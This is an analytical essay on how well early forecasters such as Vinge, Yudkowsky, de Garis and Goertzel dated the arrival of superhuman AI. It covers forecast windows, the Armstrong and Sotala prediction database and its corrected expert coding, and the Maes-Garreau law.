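Vinge never moved his date, but that isn't obviously a virtue either. When he repeated 2030 in 2018, half of his window had passed without a superhuman mind, and computers had exceeded Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. It would be surprising if 25 years of evidence had given him no reason to move the date in either direction. De Garis did change his mind, and his date moved so much later partly because he raised the standard for what counts as an artilect.

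### Trends, limits and projects

All four forecasters relied at some point on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Their agreement that superhuman machines will arrive this century is therefore much weaker support than agreement among four independent forecasts would be. De Garis's physical limits don't add a separate estimate, since he took his dates from the same trend.

The forecasts differ in whether the date depended on the forecaster's own project. In 1999 Yudkowsky hoped for 2005 if he was in charge and expected 2020 if he wasn't. In 2001 he gave 2008 for his institute and 2021 for the hardware trend. In 2007 Goertzel gave about 2012 for his own team and 2020 for the field. In each case the date for the forecaster's own project was 8 to 15 years earlier than the other date.

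Yudkowsky's 2008 date is now wrong by almost 18 years and his 2021 date by about five. The larger miss doesn't show that the project dates did worse, because until the event happens, a later date always looks better, even one as late as 2500.

Intermediate milestones are a fairer test, because anyone can check them whether or not AGI has arrived. De Garis, Webmind and OpenCog all missed the dates they set for such milestones. Hardware forecasters did better at predicting hardware. Moravec's supercomputer forecast was only two years off, although de Garis's forecast of one bit per atom by 2020 failed badly. People who extended a trend in chips were mostly forecasting the continuation of work that thousands of engineers were already doing, while the project builders were forecasting their own success at something nobody had done.

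Armstrong and Sotala cite psychological research showing that managers are often quite good at estimating how long a project will take, provided they aren't directly involved in it. Yudkowsky, de Garis and Goertzel were all deeply involved in their own projects. Lack of money explains some of their delays, but a good estimate would have allowed for the likelihood that they wouldn't get it.

### Whether width saved the windows

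The forecast windows that Vinge published in 1993 and de Garis in 1989 are still open, while the one Yudkowsky published in October 2001 has failed. Vinge's spans 25 years, de Garis's 30 and Yudkowsky's 15. If Yudkowsky's had ended ten years later, in 2030 like Vinge's, it would also still be open.

A wide window has a cost, which shows up when the forecaster has to divide a fixed amount of confidence among the years. Yudkowsky put 90% on his. Vinge and de Garis gave no probabilities, but suppose they had also chosen 90%, and that all three spread it evenly:

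Yudkowsky, 2005–2020: 90% ÷ 16 years ≈ 5.6% a year

Vinge, 2005–2030: 90% ÷ 26 years ≈ 3.5% a year

De Garis, 2009–2039: 90% ÷ 31 years ≈ 2.9% a year

If a superhuman machine had arrived in 2015, Yudkowsky would have deserved the most credit, because he gave that year the highest probability. If one arrives in 2029, Vinge will have given that year a 3.5% probability, while Yudkowsky will have given at most 10% to all the years outside his window combined. Vinge's wider range of years therefore helped his forecast, though it would have earned him less credit than Yudkowsky if the machine had arrived early.

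An open window can also be in worse shape than it looks. Twenty-two of Vinge's 26 years are almost over. Suppose that a reader in 1993 gave 90% to the window, 5% to earlier years and 5% to later years or never. Only the last four years of the window are left, worth about 14%, against 5% for anything later:

14 ÷ (14 + 5) ≈ 74%

The reader's confidence in the 2030 limit should therefore have fallen from 95% to about 74% just because nothing had happened yet. Recent progress in AI is a good reason to raise it again, but Vinge didn't have that evidence when he chose the window.

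### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala published the best-known study of such forecasts in 2012. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some sort of date for human-level AI.

Few of the 95 predictions came in a convenient form, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year, which he called its median estimate. He took the midpoint of a range, rounded down. If a predictor named a year with a 50% probability, he used that year, and he used the median expert's answer for a group of experts. When a prediction covered only partial AI or superintelligence, Armstrong left the date uncorrected because the database contained about as many of each.

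He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline. Vinge used that phrase in the abstract of his 1993 paper. As a deadline it gives 2023, and as a range starting in 1993 it has a midpoint of 2008. The window in the body of the paper has its midpoint in 2017. The paper could therefore have entered the database under any of three dates, up to 15 years apart.

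Armstrong and Sotala found very little agreement. Predictions were commonly fifty years apart, even among those they labelled expert. The most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions labelled expert (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

One cynical explanation for the 16-to-25-year cluster is that predictors choose a date close enough to make their work seem important but too far away to be proved wrong during their present careers. The four forecasters don't follow this pattern closely. By Armstrong's midpoint rule, Vinge's window was 24 years ahead and Yudkowsky's 2021 was about 20, both within the cluster. But Yudkowsky's October 2001 window was only 11 years ahead, Goertzel's 2006 and 2024 dates were 10 and 5, and de Garis's two windows for artilects were 35 and 64.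 The explanation fits Yudkowsky and Goertzel poorly because both named dates well within their working lives, when a missed forecast could still hurt their reputations.

The study's most quoted result, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. It did have a column for predictions that rested on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained judgement or a non-expert's reliance on experts. The number of entries with that label, 62, matched the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

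The mix-up put Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and others in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons on a particular occasion. It put Goertzel, who had spent his career on AI, among the non-experts. Grace thought the two categories still overlapped quite a lot, but not enough to conclude anything about experts.

Armstrong then sorted the predictors again by what they did, and Grace published his figures:

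| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, so the exact percentages mean little, but the groups no longer look alike. People trying to build AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* supports this with a cleaned-up version of the data, which leaves 65 predictions after removing duplicates, survey summaries and entries that weren't really about general AI. Among predictions made since 2000, the median year by which AGI researchers thought AI more likely than not was 2033, compared with 2051 for other AI researchers.

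That 18-year gap has two obvious explanations. People who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it, and people who work on it may come to believe, or need to say, that it is close. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and both seem plausible for Goertzel and Yudkowsky.

The dates also depend on who chooses to forecast in public. When AI Impacts compared the public statements with surveys of roughly similar people, the surveys gave dates about a decade later. Someone who expects AI in 2150 has little reason to announce it. Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012) explains a related distortion in the early record. Nobody in the database gave a horizon longer than fifty years before the 1990s, because sceptics then tended to call AI impossible rather than give a date.

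The resemblance between failed predictions and the rest is weaker evidence against the rest than it first appears. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that comparing failures with all predictions isn't the same as comparing old predictions with new ones. A prediction could fail by 2012 only if it was made early enough or had a short enough horizon. The few very early predictions also may not have been typical of their time. All six from before 1980 had horizons below the database's median of 30 years, but the 63 people who answered a survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie in the early 1970s were apparently more pessimistic.

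A date can be right even if it reflects a shared habit of putting AI about twenty years away. The median prediction in the database was 2030, and it stayed there after AI Impacts cleaned the data. It looked like another example of that habit in 2012, but in December 2026 it looks like a reasonable guess, even though the individual predictions varied widely.

### Just in time for the forecaster

In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, suspected a more personal bias. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had noticed that several colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in Austria in 1993, she collected public predictions of when this would be possible and compared them with the year each predictor would turn 70. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched for every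 predictor.

Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data, so Kelly collected predictions of the Singularity and the predictors' birth dates himself. He named his proposed law after her and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope. Under this law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall before the Maes-Garreau point, the latest date at which a prediction can come true within its author's lifetime. About half of the predictions he collected put the Singularity within the predictor's lifetime, assuming that the predictor lived to 100. This is weak support for a law about "most" predictions, especially with such a generous lifespan.

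Kelly's chart was also unreliable. He gave 2005 for Yudkowsky, which a critic complained was only the low end of Yudkowsky's range of 2005 to 2020. Even 2020 would still fit Kelly's law, because Yudkowsky would be only 41 then. The same critic objected that Kelly gave 2004 for the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had spread his probability over the whole century and beyond. Kelly also left out Good and others who had predicted superhuman machines without using the word "Singularity".

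Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea on 55 predictions whose authors' life expectancy they could estimate. Only 12 of the dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the author's expected death. An earlier count had found 6 out of 37. AI Impacts instead compared the predictors' ages with how far away they placed AI. If everybody expected AI at about age 80, a 30-year-old would put it 50 years away and a 70-year-old only ten. But the correlation between age and predicted distance was −0.017, which is practically zero.

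These results are strong evidence against Maes's claim that the dates cluster near the end of the predictor's life, but much weaker evidence against Kelly's law as he worded it, which requires only that the date come before death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* adds that a wish to avoid dying should affect predictions of uploading or the Singularity more than predictions of human-level AI, because human-level AI wouldn't by itself prevent anyone's death. Most of the database concerns human-level AI, so the bias could still exist among people who forecast the Singularity, as these four did.

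Vinge was born in 1944, de Garis in 1947, Goertzel in 1966 and Yudkowsky in 1979. The ages below are those each would reach in the year at the midpoint of his forecast window.

| Forecast | Year | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | 2017 | 73 |
| De Garis, 1989 | 2024 | 77 |
| De Garis, 2001 | 2031 at the earliest | 84 |
| Yudkowsky, January 2001 | 2008 | 29 |
| Yudkowsky, by May 2001 | 2021 | 42 |
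| Goertzel, 2006 | 2016 | 50 |
| Goertzel, 2026 | 2029 | 63 |

With Maes's age of 70 and a margin of five years, only Vinge's forecast fits the pattern. With an age of 80, the lifespan Kelly gives for the baby-boom generation, only de Garis's 1989 forecast fits. Whether the pattern appears therefore depends on the age and margin chosen.

De Garis's 2001 forecast is the clearest exception, because he ruled out artilects within his lifetime even though he wanted to see one. But he also forecast a war that kills billions, so Kelly could say that the forecast falls outside his law, which covers only "favourable" predictions.

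The other dates do fall within the forecasters' expected lifetimes, but this would happen even if they did not fear death. A 45-year-old who puts AI 20 years away will expect to see it at 65. Kelly himself suggested another explanation, that people picture the future within their own lives because they find it hard to imagine the world after they have died. Vinge died in March 2024 at 79, almost seven years before his forecast window closed.

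### Why four people can't give an error rate

Until a superhuman machine exists, a forecast of its arrival can only be wrong or still open. Wrong forecasts therefore accumulate first, however good the forecasters are, and a simple count of the forecasts that have come due would make people who date the singularity look nearly always wrong. Vinge's lower limit of 2005 could come true early only because it was a forecast that no such machine would arrive before then.

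The number of people is also too small. Imagine that 47% of all such forecasts miss. Four independent forecasts would still all miss about once in twenty times:

0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05

Even if all four forecasters were wrong, that would be barely enough evidence to rule out a miss rate of just under half. Counting every statement separately wouldn't help much, because Yudkowsky's dates of 2008, 2010 and 2005–2020 all came from the same few beliefs. The four men also weren't independent of one another, since they relied on the same hardware trend and Goertzel had worked with both de Garis and Yudkowsky's institute.

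Vinge, Yudkowsky, de Garis and Goertzel are also famous partly because they made bold, dated predictions. People who thought AGI was a century away mostly didn't write essays naming the year, and those who did attracted less attention. Studying four well-known early forecasters is a good way to learn how their predictions went wrong, but a sample chosen this way would overstate how often such forecasts fail.

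A better sample would start from a list someone else had compiled for another purpose, as the essay *futurist predictions* on Dan Luu's website does with futurists. The grading also needs to be independent. Kurzweil's supporters credit him with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", or off by a year or two. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers grade his predictions, they found the predictions surprisingly good but Kurzweil's assessment of his own record very inaccurate.
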